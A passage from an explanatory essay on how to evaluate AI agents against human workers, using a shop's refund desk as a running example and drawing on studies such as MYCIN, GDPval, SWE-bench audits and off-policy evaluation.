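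Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more or less accurate than the people. With 200 cases and c = 0.1, better models passed 98% of the time and worse models about 1% of the time. With 100 cases, better models still passed 88% of the time. At any rate of wrongly accepted models, the method accepted more good models than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

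On real data, the 71 passes out of 201 mentioned earlier came from the default prompt. When Omar and colleagues counted a pass under any of up to five kinds of prompt, the total rose to 95, or 47%. That somewhat overstates the models' performance, since each had several chances. In 49 of the 71 default passes, the model raised the panel's agreement above the human level. Every model passed at guessing the star rating from a restaurant review. None passed at judging how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer sounded. On loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61, so people consistently saw something that the models missed.

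The looser margin for contested work becomes a problem when people hardly agree at all. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed between 62% and 92% of the time when the alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that minimum, including people's preferences between synthetic voices, so a pass on those datasets means little. The minimum serves the same purpose as the 0.70 in the essay rules but is far lower. A shop choosing an agent to issue refunds on its own should want a figure nearer 0.70, and if its clerks can't reach that level of agreement with each other, its refund policy needs rewriting.

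### Paying for second opinions

Most workplaces have one human submission per case. The refund desk has 1,000 decisions by clerks from its shadow run but doesn't know how often a second clerk would have decided differently. It has to pay for second decisions to find out, so supporters of a plain agreement rate can fairly say that their method costs nothing extra.

For decisions, the comparison takes a modest amount of work. Refunds are a harder case than most, because a good agent is harder to tell from a poor one when there are only two possible answers. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with 200 cases, better models passed 82% of the time on two-answer tasks and at least 98% when there were four or more answers. Suppose the shop therefore takes 200 requests and has two more clerks decide each one. That makes 400 extra decisions, or about 27 hours of work at four minutes each. The clerks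 can use closed files they haven't seen before, showing only what the first clerk knew. Mixing these files into the ordinary queue is better where possible, because people who know they are being compared may take unusual care and set a higher standard than clerks meet in their normal work.

The shop should get separate results for returns, missing parcels and faulty goods, although this costs more. Calderon and colleagues recommend running the test separately in each area, with one correction for multiple tests across all of them. The shop can start with the type of request it most wants to hand over. The second opinions are useful even if the agent fails, since they show where the clerks interpret the rules differently.

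### Typical and correct

Passing either test shows that the agent agrees with the clerks about as well as a typical clerk does, not that its decisions are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible score for decisions. In the example, the agent gained seven points against Carl on requests that he alone refused. If Carl was the only clerk who had read the new returns policy, the agent gained those points by repeating his colleagues' mistake.

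Omar and colleagues checked how closely passing the test tracks accuracy, using small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle with known correct labels. The average person labeled 94% of them correctly. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they compared, 9 were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right and their mistakes are scattered. It is weaker evidence for a refund desk, where the clerks may all have learned the same wrong rule from the same supervisor. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

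An agent's agreement with a whole group can also hide poor agreement with part of it. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the full pool of 123 raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among the Latinx raters. At a refund desk, the small group might be two clerks who used to work on fraud. Their refusals would look like personal quirks next to the votes of ten colleagues, and an agent that ignored them would still score well.

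The comparison is also easier for the agent to pass if the people in it are less skilled. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak annotators to let a model pass, and they ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed. An employer could make the test too easy by accident, by comparing the agent with whoever was free that week. When there is one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that scores the agent and the ordinary workers by how closely each matches the expert. The refund desk could have its most experienced clerk decide the 200 requests, then check whether the agent matches those decisions more closely than the newer clerks do. This requires less duplicate work from senior staff, but it relies heavily on one person's judgment.

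### Letters and sequences of actions

Both teams built their tests for labels, such as a category or a score from 1 to 5. Neither team has tested them on work at anything like the scale of refund letters, code or a series of steps in a computer system.

Calderon and colleagues included one free-text task, in which people described abstract shapes in a few words. They scored the match between two descriptions by embedding similarity, and the verdict depended on the embedding model. On the same descriptions, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed with two embedding models, with winning rates of 0.66 and 0.62, and failed with two others, with rates of 0.42 and 0.32. If the choice of similarity measure can reverse the result for phrases like "ice skater", it can also reverse it for a page of explanation to an angry customer.

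Where possible, the shop should first turn the output into labels, using the same field-by-field and final-state comparisons as for the agreement rate. It can then count how often the clerks disagree on a field, so the tests apply unchanged.

The explanation and the tone are harder to score. Good letters, like good patches, can differ so much that people agree very little on the wording. An agent could match that low level of agreement even with a bad letter. Adding more clerks would not solve this, because the problem is scoring letters by resemblance. Someone has to read the letters and judge which ones are good.

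## The case for judging the work itself

The shop compares the agent's letters with the clerks' only because clerks usually write good ones, so similarity is a proxy for quality. Supporters of adjudication argue that the shop should judge quality directly wherever possible, instead of relying on the comparison.

For decisions, this takes surprisingly little effort. The refund agent and the clerks disagreed on 60 of 1,000 requests. The shop could give those 60 files to a senior colleague, who decides which answer was right without knowing who gave it. This is adjudication. Suppose the clerks were right on 36 of the 60 and the agent on 24. The two gave the same answer on the other 940 requests, so those can't separate them:

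agent's error rate − clerks' error rate = (requests only the clerk got right − requests only the agent got right) / all requests

The gap is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. The shop could tell from the agreement rate only that the gap was at most 6 points. Adjudication can also show that the agent is better than the clerks, which an agreement rate can't do because it counts every disagreement against the agent. If the colleague had sided with the agent on 40 of the 60 requests, the agent's error rate would have been 2 points below the clerks'.

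Letters offer no such shortcut, because almost every pair differs and someone has to read both.

### A good start and a failed paper

Resemblance is especially misleading on long jobs, where an agent can start out like an expert and finish badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation, a term hospitals also use for silent trials, but here the researchers graded the agents' papers on quality, not on how closely they matched the originals.

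The authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, Personas, is about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The other, TabPFN, is about finding a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables loses accuracy on new data. The findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. Having spent months on the same questions, the authors were well placed to tell whether an agent had made progress.

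Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for renting processors, a computer of its own and full access to the web. The sixth day was an extension, which the team granted after both agents had handed in drafts that their own automated reviewer rated a weak reject. The team also fixed a software bug and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more readably. The authors then filled in conference review forms:

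| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Yet the agents began much as the authors had, with candidate hypotheses that both graders said resembled their own first approaches. The literature reviews also impressed the graders, and the agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented machines. Their judgment failed later, when they tested good ideas on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, treated the weak results as refutations, and switched to safer claims. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the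 kind requested could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap".

If the team had scored the agents on how closely their first ideas matched the experts', both might well have passed. A refund agent could also pass such a test and still get a long job wrong. When investigating a suspicious run of claims, it might open the same records as a clerk and form the same suspicion, then accuse the wrong customer because it stopped looking too soon.

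Criticism didn't make the papers good enough. The automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To check whether the fault lay with one model or its supporting software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and most of that went on trying out hypotheses before testing one at scale. By the team's account, its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with a real change, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial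 ones.

Two papers are little evidence about agents in general, or even about AI research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But some of the faults don't depend on the graders' taste. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

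The sample was small because each paper needed an expert on its exact question and days of that expert's time. Anyone who wants to judge the work itself instead of using agreement rates has to say who will do the judging.

### Hiding who did the work

Of these limits, the graders' knowledge of who wrote the papers is the easiest to remove, and medical researchers did so in the 1970s. MYCIN was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. Its developers had already tested it on blood infections, with encouraging results, but these were hard to interpret because the evaluators knew which advice was the program's and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

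*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared treatments prescribed by the computer program MYCIN with treatments prescribed by people. According to the fuller account in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult and varied cases of infectious meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote their own recommendation for each case, then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a uniform format. The raters didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

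They judged each prescription to be equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. An agreement rate would have counted only the first group as successes.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
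| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

Experts who didn't know the source of the advice found MYCIN's about as acceptable as the specialists'. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to show that the program was better than the specialists.

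Including human prescriptions in the same pile matters as much as the blinding, because a score of 65% looks poor without the five specialists' average of 55.5% beside it. The raters often disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the raters did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Judging the work therefore moves disagreement to the judges rather than removing it. NeurIPS found the same when it gave a set of papers to two committees, which, according to Kirgis and colleagues, disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A refund desk that asks one supervisor to judge will get only that supervisor's view, so a second person should judge some of the same files.

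The last column checks the prescriptions against the infection that doctors eventually identified. This standard is firmer than opinion but narrower, because only the raters could mark a prescriber down for giving unnecessary drugs. The doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable infection, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

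Blinding is harder when a language model writes the work, because its style may give it away. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of how well language models answer medical questions, asks researchers to check whether blinding worked, for instance by asking the judges if they could identify the AI's answers. At the refund desk, the shop would put both letters into the same template, remove names and times, and shuffle the order. For each of 60 pairs, the judge would pick the better letter and then guess which one the agent wrote. Random guessing would give about 30 correct answers. If the judge gets 45 right, the shop should ask what gave the agent away. Typing errors should stay in, even though they suggest a human author, because customers would see them.

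OpenAI's GDPval applies the same design on a much larger scale. According to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*, it covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals wrote and completed the tasks, several AI models completed the same tasks, and other professionals from the same fields compared the results without knowing who had produced each one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* describes a full set of 30 tasks per occupation and a smaller set of 220, on which OpenAI reported its first results in September 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work judged as good as or better than the professionals' on 47.6% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 38.8%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, which was about fifteen months old at the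 time.

Because a tie counts as a success, parity on this measure is above 50%. If graders call a tie on 20% of tasks, two equally good workers will each win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. The best model in 2025 was therefore further behind the professionals than 47.6% suggests. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while CoinGeek says GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. An organisation that cares more about correct figures than attractive slides should have its judges score accuracy and appearance separately.

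Those models are now old. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own adaptation of the tasks, called GDPval-AA v2, and in September 2026 it found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a gap of 45 points means that the lower-rated side would be expected to win about 44% of direct comparisons. The newer model took far fewer turns per task, 24 against 45. This result ranks models against each other and leaves open how either would do against a professional. It does show that an agent's standing on a kind of work can fall when its supplier replaces the model, even with one that does better elsewhere. (Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's test of business workflows.)

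GDPval can suggest which kinds of work are worth trying, but it can't replace a test on the shop's own files.

### Choosing which cases to judge

Judging every case would remove much of the point of handing the work over. Keegan Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, shows how to learn a lot from 192 judgments. Wang studied a scheduling system for home-care agencies that decides, when a client's shift needs filling, whether to contact each caregiver about it. GPT-5.4-nano made these decisions in production. Wang trained a smaller and much cheaper model, Qwen3-8B, on 11,621 recorded decisions and compared it with the record on 880 others. The record is therefore an earlier agent's work, and human decisions enter the comparison only at the adjudication.

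The small model matched the record on 803 of the 880 cases, or 91.3%. Wang also gave GPT-5.4-nano 150 of its past cases again. Its self-agreement, the share of cases on which it repeated its recorded answer, was only 72.7%. A team that required 95% agreement would have rejected the small model for not matching answers that GPT-5.4-nano itself often failed to repeat.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If a model gives its usual answer to each case with probability q and the opposite answer otherwise, it will agree with itself on q² + (1 − q)² of cases, which is 72.7% when q is about 0.84. Another model that always gave the usual answer would match the record on 84% of cases, or fewer if the inconsistency was concentrated in some of them. The actual match was 91.3%, so the record must have differed in some way from the answers GPT-5.4-nano gave the second time. One possible reason is that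 Wang removed recorded rejections that cited no firm conflict, which would have made the record more consistent.

Neither figure shows which model was right, so a professional home-care scheduler judged a sample of cases without knowing which model had decided what. Wang included every case on which the models differed and a random share of the rest:

| | Cases | Cases judged | Cases each judgment stands for |
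|---|---|---|---|
| Small model and record differed | 77 | 77 | 1 |
| Both rejected the caregiver | 235 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Both approved the caregiver | 568 | 66 | 8.6 |

On the 77 disagreements, the scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the record 29 times. If the two were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would come up about 4% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

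The disagreements alone are enough to compare the two models. By the formula above, the small model's error rate should be 19 / 880, or 2.2 points, lower than the record's. They can't show how often either model is right, and a plain average over the 192 judgments would mislead, because disagreements made up 40% of the sample but only 9% of the cases. Wang therefore reweighted the results:

accuracy = (77 × a + 235 × b + 568 × c) / 880

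Here a, b and c are the shares of judged cases in each row of the table on which the model matched the scheduler. This gives 88.8% for the small model and 86.6% for the record, the same gap of 2.2 points.

The sample of agreed cases also exposes errors where both parties gave the same wrong answer. Wang's figures imply that the small model was wrong on about 99 of the 880 cases, and that the record was also wrong on about 70 of those. A team that looked only at disagreements would have missed about 70% of the small model's mistakes. The figure of 70 rests on 115 judgments and could easily be off by a few dozen in either direction, but even 30 or 40 hidden mistakes would be worth knowing about.

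Adjudication also changed which kinds of mistakes the small model appeared to make. Measured against the record, it approved 23.2% of the caregivers the record had rejected, only slightly more than the 21.8% that GPT-5.4-nano approved on its second attempt. Measured against the scheduler's judgment, it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the record. It wrongly rejected far fewer people than the record did, 2.4% against 9.8%. The small model is more accurate overall than the record but also more permissive, so the choice between them depends on whether contacting an unsuitable caregiver is worse than missing a suitable one.

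These findings depend on one scheduler, whose own consistency Wang didn't measure, and on replayed cases, since the small model wasn't yet in use. Cases from the same agency are probably alike, so the 880 cases provide less evidence than 880 independent ones would. But the sampling plan would suit any shadow run where the agent's and human's decisions can be classed as the same or different. The refund desk would judge all 60 disagreements, plus 20 or more shared refusals and perhaps 60 of the shared approvals.

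### Outcomes nobody gets to see

The outcome of a decision is often the best evidence of whether it was right. If a clerk refunds a pair of headphones and they come back to the warehouse, a technician can test them. The refund agent would have refused 30 customers whom the clerks refunded, so the shop can test those 30 returns and count how many of the refusals would have been wrong.

In the other 30 disagreements, the clerks refused refunds that the agent would have paid. The customers kept their headphones and nobody tested them, so the shop can't tell whether the agent would have wasted its money or corrected the clerks' mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the human decisions determine which cases ever get a known answer.

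*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Some AI models can detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. The correct diagnosis is therefore known only for patients whose doctor ordered the scan, and a model tested on those patients may do much worse on everyone else.

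As an invented example, suppose the model detects 80% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 30% of the scanned patients have the disease, 77% of the model's alarms are right. If only 5% of all patients with an electrocardiogram have it, 30% of the same model's alarms are right. The records would show only the first figure. Joshi and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to allow for such differences, and note that the model could instead run only on patients who are due a scan. Using it that way would match the evidence, but it would not find the people whom doctors miss.

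#### What past choices can reveal

A shop can sometimes estimate the missing results from its records. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one way of making decisions would have turned out, using cases that someone else decided. It works because people decide similar cases differently. Suppose 200 customers say that a parcel never arrived, although the driver's photograph shows the right front door. The clerks refunded 160 and refused 40, mostly depending on who was on shift. The agent would refuse all 200, and the shop wants to know how many of the agent's refusals would be wrong.

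The 40 refusals are the only cases with a result for the choice the agent would make. Suppose the courier later admits that 6 of those parcels went astray. The clerks refused one claim in five, so each refusal stands for five claims, and the estimate is 30 wrong refusals in 200, or 15%. The general formula is:

estimated result = (1 / n) × sum of r(i) / p(i), over the cases where clerk and agent made the same choice

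Here n is the number of cases, r(i) is the result in case i (1 for a wrong refusal and 0 otherwise, in this example), and p(i) is the probability that a clerk would make that choice on a file like that one. The method suits work on which clerks disagree, because their disagreements provide the evidence. Those same disagreements limit how high any agent's agreement rate can go.

The estimate assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both the clerk's choice and the result. If the clerks refused mainly when they recognised a customer who had made false claims before, the 40 refused customers were less honest than the other 160, and 15% is too low. The estimate also assumes that the clerks sometimes made the same choice as the agent. If they always refunded such claims, p is zero and the records contain no evidence about refusing. If they refused two in a hundred, each refusal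 counts as 50 claims, and one unusual customer could change the estimate.

The method works even less well for tasks with several steps, because the probabilities of agreement at each step multiply. If a clerk has a 0.8 probability of making the same choice as the agent at each of five steps, the clerk will follow the agent's path to the end in only about a third of cases.

Joshi and colleagues want developers of medical AI to use off-policy evaluation to choose between models before paying for a clinical trial. They describe the methods as largely unknown, little used or not widely accepted, and warn that researchers must check how much the results depend on assumptions that may not hold. For the parcels, the shop could ask how much more honest the 160 refunded customers would have to be before the agent's refusals became unacceptable. If a small difference would be enough, the estimate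 can't justify giving the agent more autonomy.

The shop can also look for the missing answer. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists ways to set a standard for diagnoses on which pathologists often disagree, including a consensus of experts, additional laboratory tests, and what later happened to the patient. A refund desk could ask the courier for the van's location records, or ask a customer to send in the headphones for testing after the clerk has refused the claim. The adjudicator would then know more than the clerk or the agent. Each check costs money, so the shop would check the disagreements and a few of the agreed cases.

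A majority vote is a poor substitute for the truth if the system being tested is one of the voters. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* compared commercial AI software with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of cats and dogs. A commentary on the study objects that it took the majority opinion as the truth and counted the software's reading as one of the votes. No surgery, laboratory result or later history settled the cases on which the software and the radiologists differed, so nobody knows which of them were right.

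Few silent trials seem to do better. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and kept the 75 that met its definition. Nearly all of these reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against the clinical truth at the trial site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness.

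Studies of finished products have a similar gap. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of AI products that read images of the eye. In 29 of them (22%), the researchers judged the product only by comparing it with people. A product that spotted a disease the doctors had missed would have looked wrong in those studies.

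## Whether human work is a sound standard

A refund agent scored on agreement with clerks loses a point when it is right and the clerk is wrong, just as an eye-scan product would for spotting what the doctors missed. How much this distorts the agreement rate depends on how often the clerks are wrong and how many of their mistakes the agent repeats. For a yes-or-no decision with one right answer, simple algebra gives the exact relation.

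### When the clerks make mistakes

Let h now stand for the clerks' accuracy, the share of requests they decide correctly, and let x be the shared-error rate. A shared error is a case in which the agent and the clerk agree and both are wrong. When only two answers are possible, two parties who are both wrong must have given the same answer. The agreement rate A therefore consists of the requests that both got right plus the shared errors, and every request falls into one of four groups:

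| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | A − x | h − (A − x) |
| Clerk wrong | (1 − h) − x | x |

Adding up the first column gives the agent's accuracy:

agent accuracy = A + 1 − h − 2x

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the same relation, written in terms of error rates.

Suppose the agent agrees with the clerks on 94% of requests and the clerks are right on 90%. The agent's accuracy is then 1.04 − 2x, where x is the share of requests that both get wrong. That share is at most 10%, because the clerks are wrong on only 10% of requests. It is at least 4%, because the clerks are right on at most 90 of the 94 requests in every 100 where the two agree. The agent's accuracy is therefore between 84% and 96%.

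An agent that was always right would match the clerks only on the 90% they got right. A shop with a pass mark of 94% would turn it away, and might accept an agent that was right 84% of the time. With clerks of the same accuracy, other agreement rates give these limits:

| Agreement rate | Shared errors, at least | Agent's accuracy, at worst | Agent's accuracy, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 75% | 95% |
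| 90% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 94% | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| 98% | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

A higher agreement rate always improves the worst case. Above 90% it also lowers the best case, and at 100% the agent repeats all the clerks' mistakes. So with a strict pass mark, the shop avoids poor agents but also rejects very good ones.

Regulators of medical tests face the same limit. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns manufacturers that two tests can agree and both be wrong. A manufacturer can report accuracy only against a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. For comparisons with any other method, the FDA recommends calling the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement"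 and publishing the full two-by-two table.

The FDA adds that these figures depend on whose decisions are used as the baseline. In the earlier refund example, the cautious agent refused all 50 requests that the clerks refused, so it agreed with 100% of their refusals. But it refused 110 requests in total, so the clerks agreed with only 45% of its refusals.

#### Estimating the shared errors

The agreement rate between two parties can't show where in its range the agent lies. Platanios and colleagues show that three parties are enough, provided that their mistakes are independent and that each does better than chance. With two clerks and an agent, the calculation is:

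agent's error rate = ½ × (1 − √(P × Q / R))

P = 2 × (agent's agreement with the first clerk) − 1

Q = 2 × (agent's agreement with the second clerk) − 1

R = 2 × (the clerks' agreement with each other) − 1

If the agent matches each clerk on 86% of requests and the clerks match each other on 82%, the agent's error rate is 5%. The same formula with the roles swapped gives an error rate of 10% for each clerk, and neither calculation requires knowing the right answer to any request.

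Mistakes at a refund desk are unlikely to be independent. If they were, an agent could never agree with a clerk of 90% accuracy on more than 90% of requests, so an agreement rate of 94% shows that their mistakes overlap. The formula also misses the errors that all three make together. Suppose each of the three is wrong on 10% of requests, with half of those errors coming from a wrong rule that all three learned and the other half occurring independently. Each pair would then agree on about 90.5% of requests, and the formula would give each an error rate of 5%.

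Platanios and colleagues have another method for mistakes that aren't independent. It looks for the error rates that fit the agreement figures with the least overlap between mistakes. On two real data sets, its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true rates. But assuming little overlap is optimistic for an agent that learned the job from the clerks' records.

The more dependable remedy is to adjudicate a sample that includes cases where the agent and the clerk agreed. The FDA describes the same design for diagnostic tests. It also warns about the problems with discrepant resolution, in which a team re-examines only the disagreements and then corrects its figures. This can turn a disagreement into a success but can never uncover a shared error, so the figures tend to improve regardless of how good the test is. Doctronic's 97% has the same flaw, because cases got a second opinion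 only where the first physician had hesitated.

When no reference standard exists for a diagnostic test, the FDA suggests that an expert panel construct one independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Similarly, a senior clerk at the refund desk could write down what makes a claim valid before reading any of the agent's drafts.

### When more than one answer is good

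Two people can handle the same case differently without either making a mistake. If a pair of headphones breaks, for example, the shop's policy may allow a refund or a replacement, and the customer may be happy with either. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes such differences from errors, such as slips of attention. Human label variation is the spread of plausible answers that people give when they are doing their best, because the case is ambiguous, the question is partly a matter of judgment, or several answers are correct.

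*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes asking people to name the relation between two terms in a medical sentence. One sentence was about patients with severe kidney failure who showed signs of a disease after receiving a drug. Some readers labelled the disease a side effect of the drug, and others said the drug caused it. Both readings are reasonable. Medical experts who labelled such sentences agreed with each other on only 30% of them.

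The experts also tended to err by marking a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express it, while ordinary readers took the sentence more literally. An experienced clerk might similarly approve a claim because a certain courier often loses parcels, even though nothing in the file supports the claim. An agent that decided from the file alone would disagree with the clerk, and it would be hard to call either of them wrong.

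Variety changes the algebra. Let v be the share of cases in which agent and clerk give different answers that are both good. With more than two possible answers, they can also give different answers that are both bad, and y is the share of those:

agent accuracy = A + 1 − h − 2x + v − y

Suppose the agent and the clerks never make a mistake, but on 20% of requests a refund and a replacement are equally good and each side picks one at random. They will differ on half of those requests. The agreement rate is 90% and v is 10%, even though the agent's accuracy is 100%. A shop that ignored v would wrongly conclude that the agent or a clerk had made a mistake on 10% of requests.

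Good evidence on the size of v comes mostly from tasks that leave more room for taste than refunds do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on two collections of human preferences between AI-written answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data for a task researchers had thought objective, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and use the term "consensus trap" for the habit of treating all such disagreement as noise.

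However, Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. Whether a parcel reached the customer's door doesn't depend on how many clerks believe it did. An organisation could also use the idea of variety to excuse every mistake its agent makes as another valid opinion, so it needs a way to tell mistakes from valid opinions.

One way to tell errors from reasonable disagreement is to ask for reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes an earlier project, VariErrNLI, in which people explained each of their answers and a second round of judges decided whether the explanation supported the answer. At the refund desk, the adjudicator could choose among four verdicts on each disagreement: clerk right, agent right, both fine, or neither. The raters who assessed MYCIN's prescriptions could similarly call a treatment acceptable without preferring it to their own.

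The shop can also check whether people disagree with each other on the same cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models mostly disagreed with people on texts that people also disagreed about. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small round of human labelling to estimate how much of a model's apparent error comes from ambiguity in the task. If two clerks each decide the same 200 requests, the shop can score the agent separately on the requests where the clerks agreed and those where they disagreed. A mismatch between the agent and the clerks is more worrying where the clerks agreed, though both clerks could still be wrong.

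People usually respond to disagreement by writing stricter rules, which does raise the agreement rate. But Aroyo and Welty found that this didn't raise quality, because people had to make choices they didn't think were valid. If the shop in the example above ruled that clerks must always offer refunds, agreement would rise by 10 points, but customers who wanted a replacement would be worse off. Some strict rules are still worth having, such as a clear return deadline, because two customers with the same late return should get the same decision. Where either answer would do, it is better for the scoring rule to accept both.

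#### One developer's fix as the answer key

The most thorough evidence of what goes wrong when a single human solution becomes the standard comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in public programs. An AI model gets a description of a fault and writes a fix, which counts as a solution if it passes the tests that came with the original developer's fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

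In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of how the developer had written the fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used any other name failed.
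- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case the developer had fixed three faults at once, the description covered only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that were hard for its model, so the share of problems with bad tests in the whole set is lower than 59.4%. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include others. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its models' scores are too low, although the same report contains evidence that some were too high.

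OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

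A refund letter has the same two kinds of accidental detail. If the clerk added a 10% voucher out of kindness, a rule that counts the agent's letter as a mismatch for lacking one is too wide. A rule that accepts only the clerk's reason code is too narrow when another code describes the same situation. Before scoring, the shop should list what the policy and the file require, and leave out anything else the clerk did. Reading 50 mismatches would show how well the list works.

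### When the agent has learned the staff's mistakes

An agent can learn from the people it is supposed to match, either through training on their past work or from examples that developers put in its instructions. This raises its agreement with them, but part of the increase may be shared errors.

*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), describes a case from long before modern AI. A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview, hoping to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90% to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how often they agree, but the school treated it much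 like an agreement rate. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

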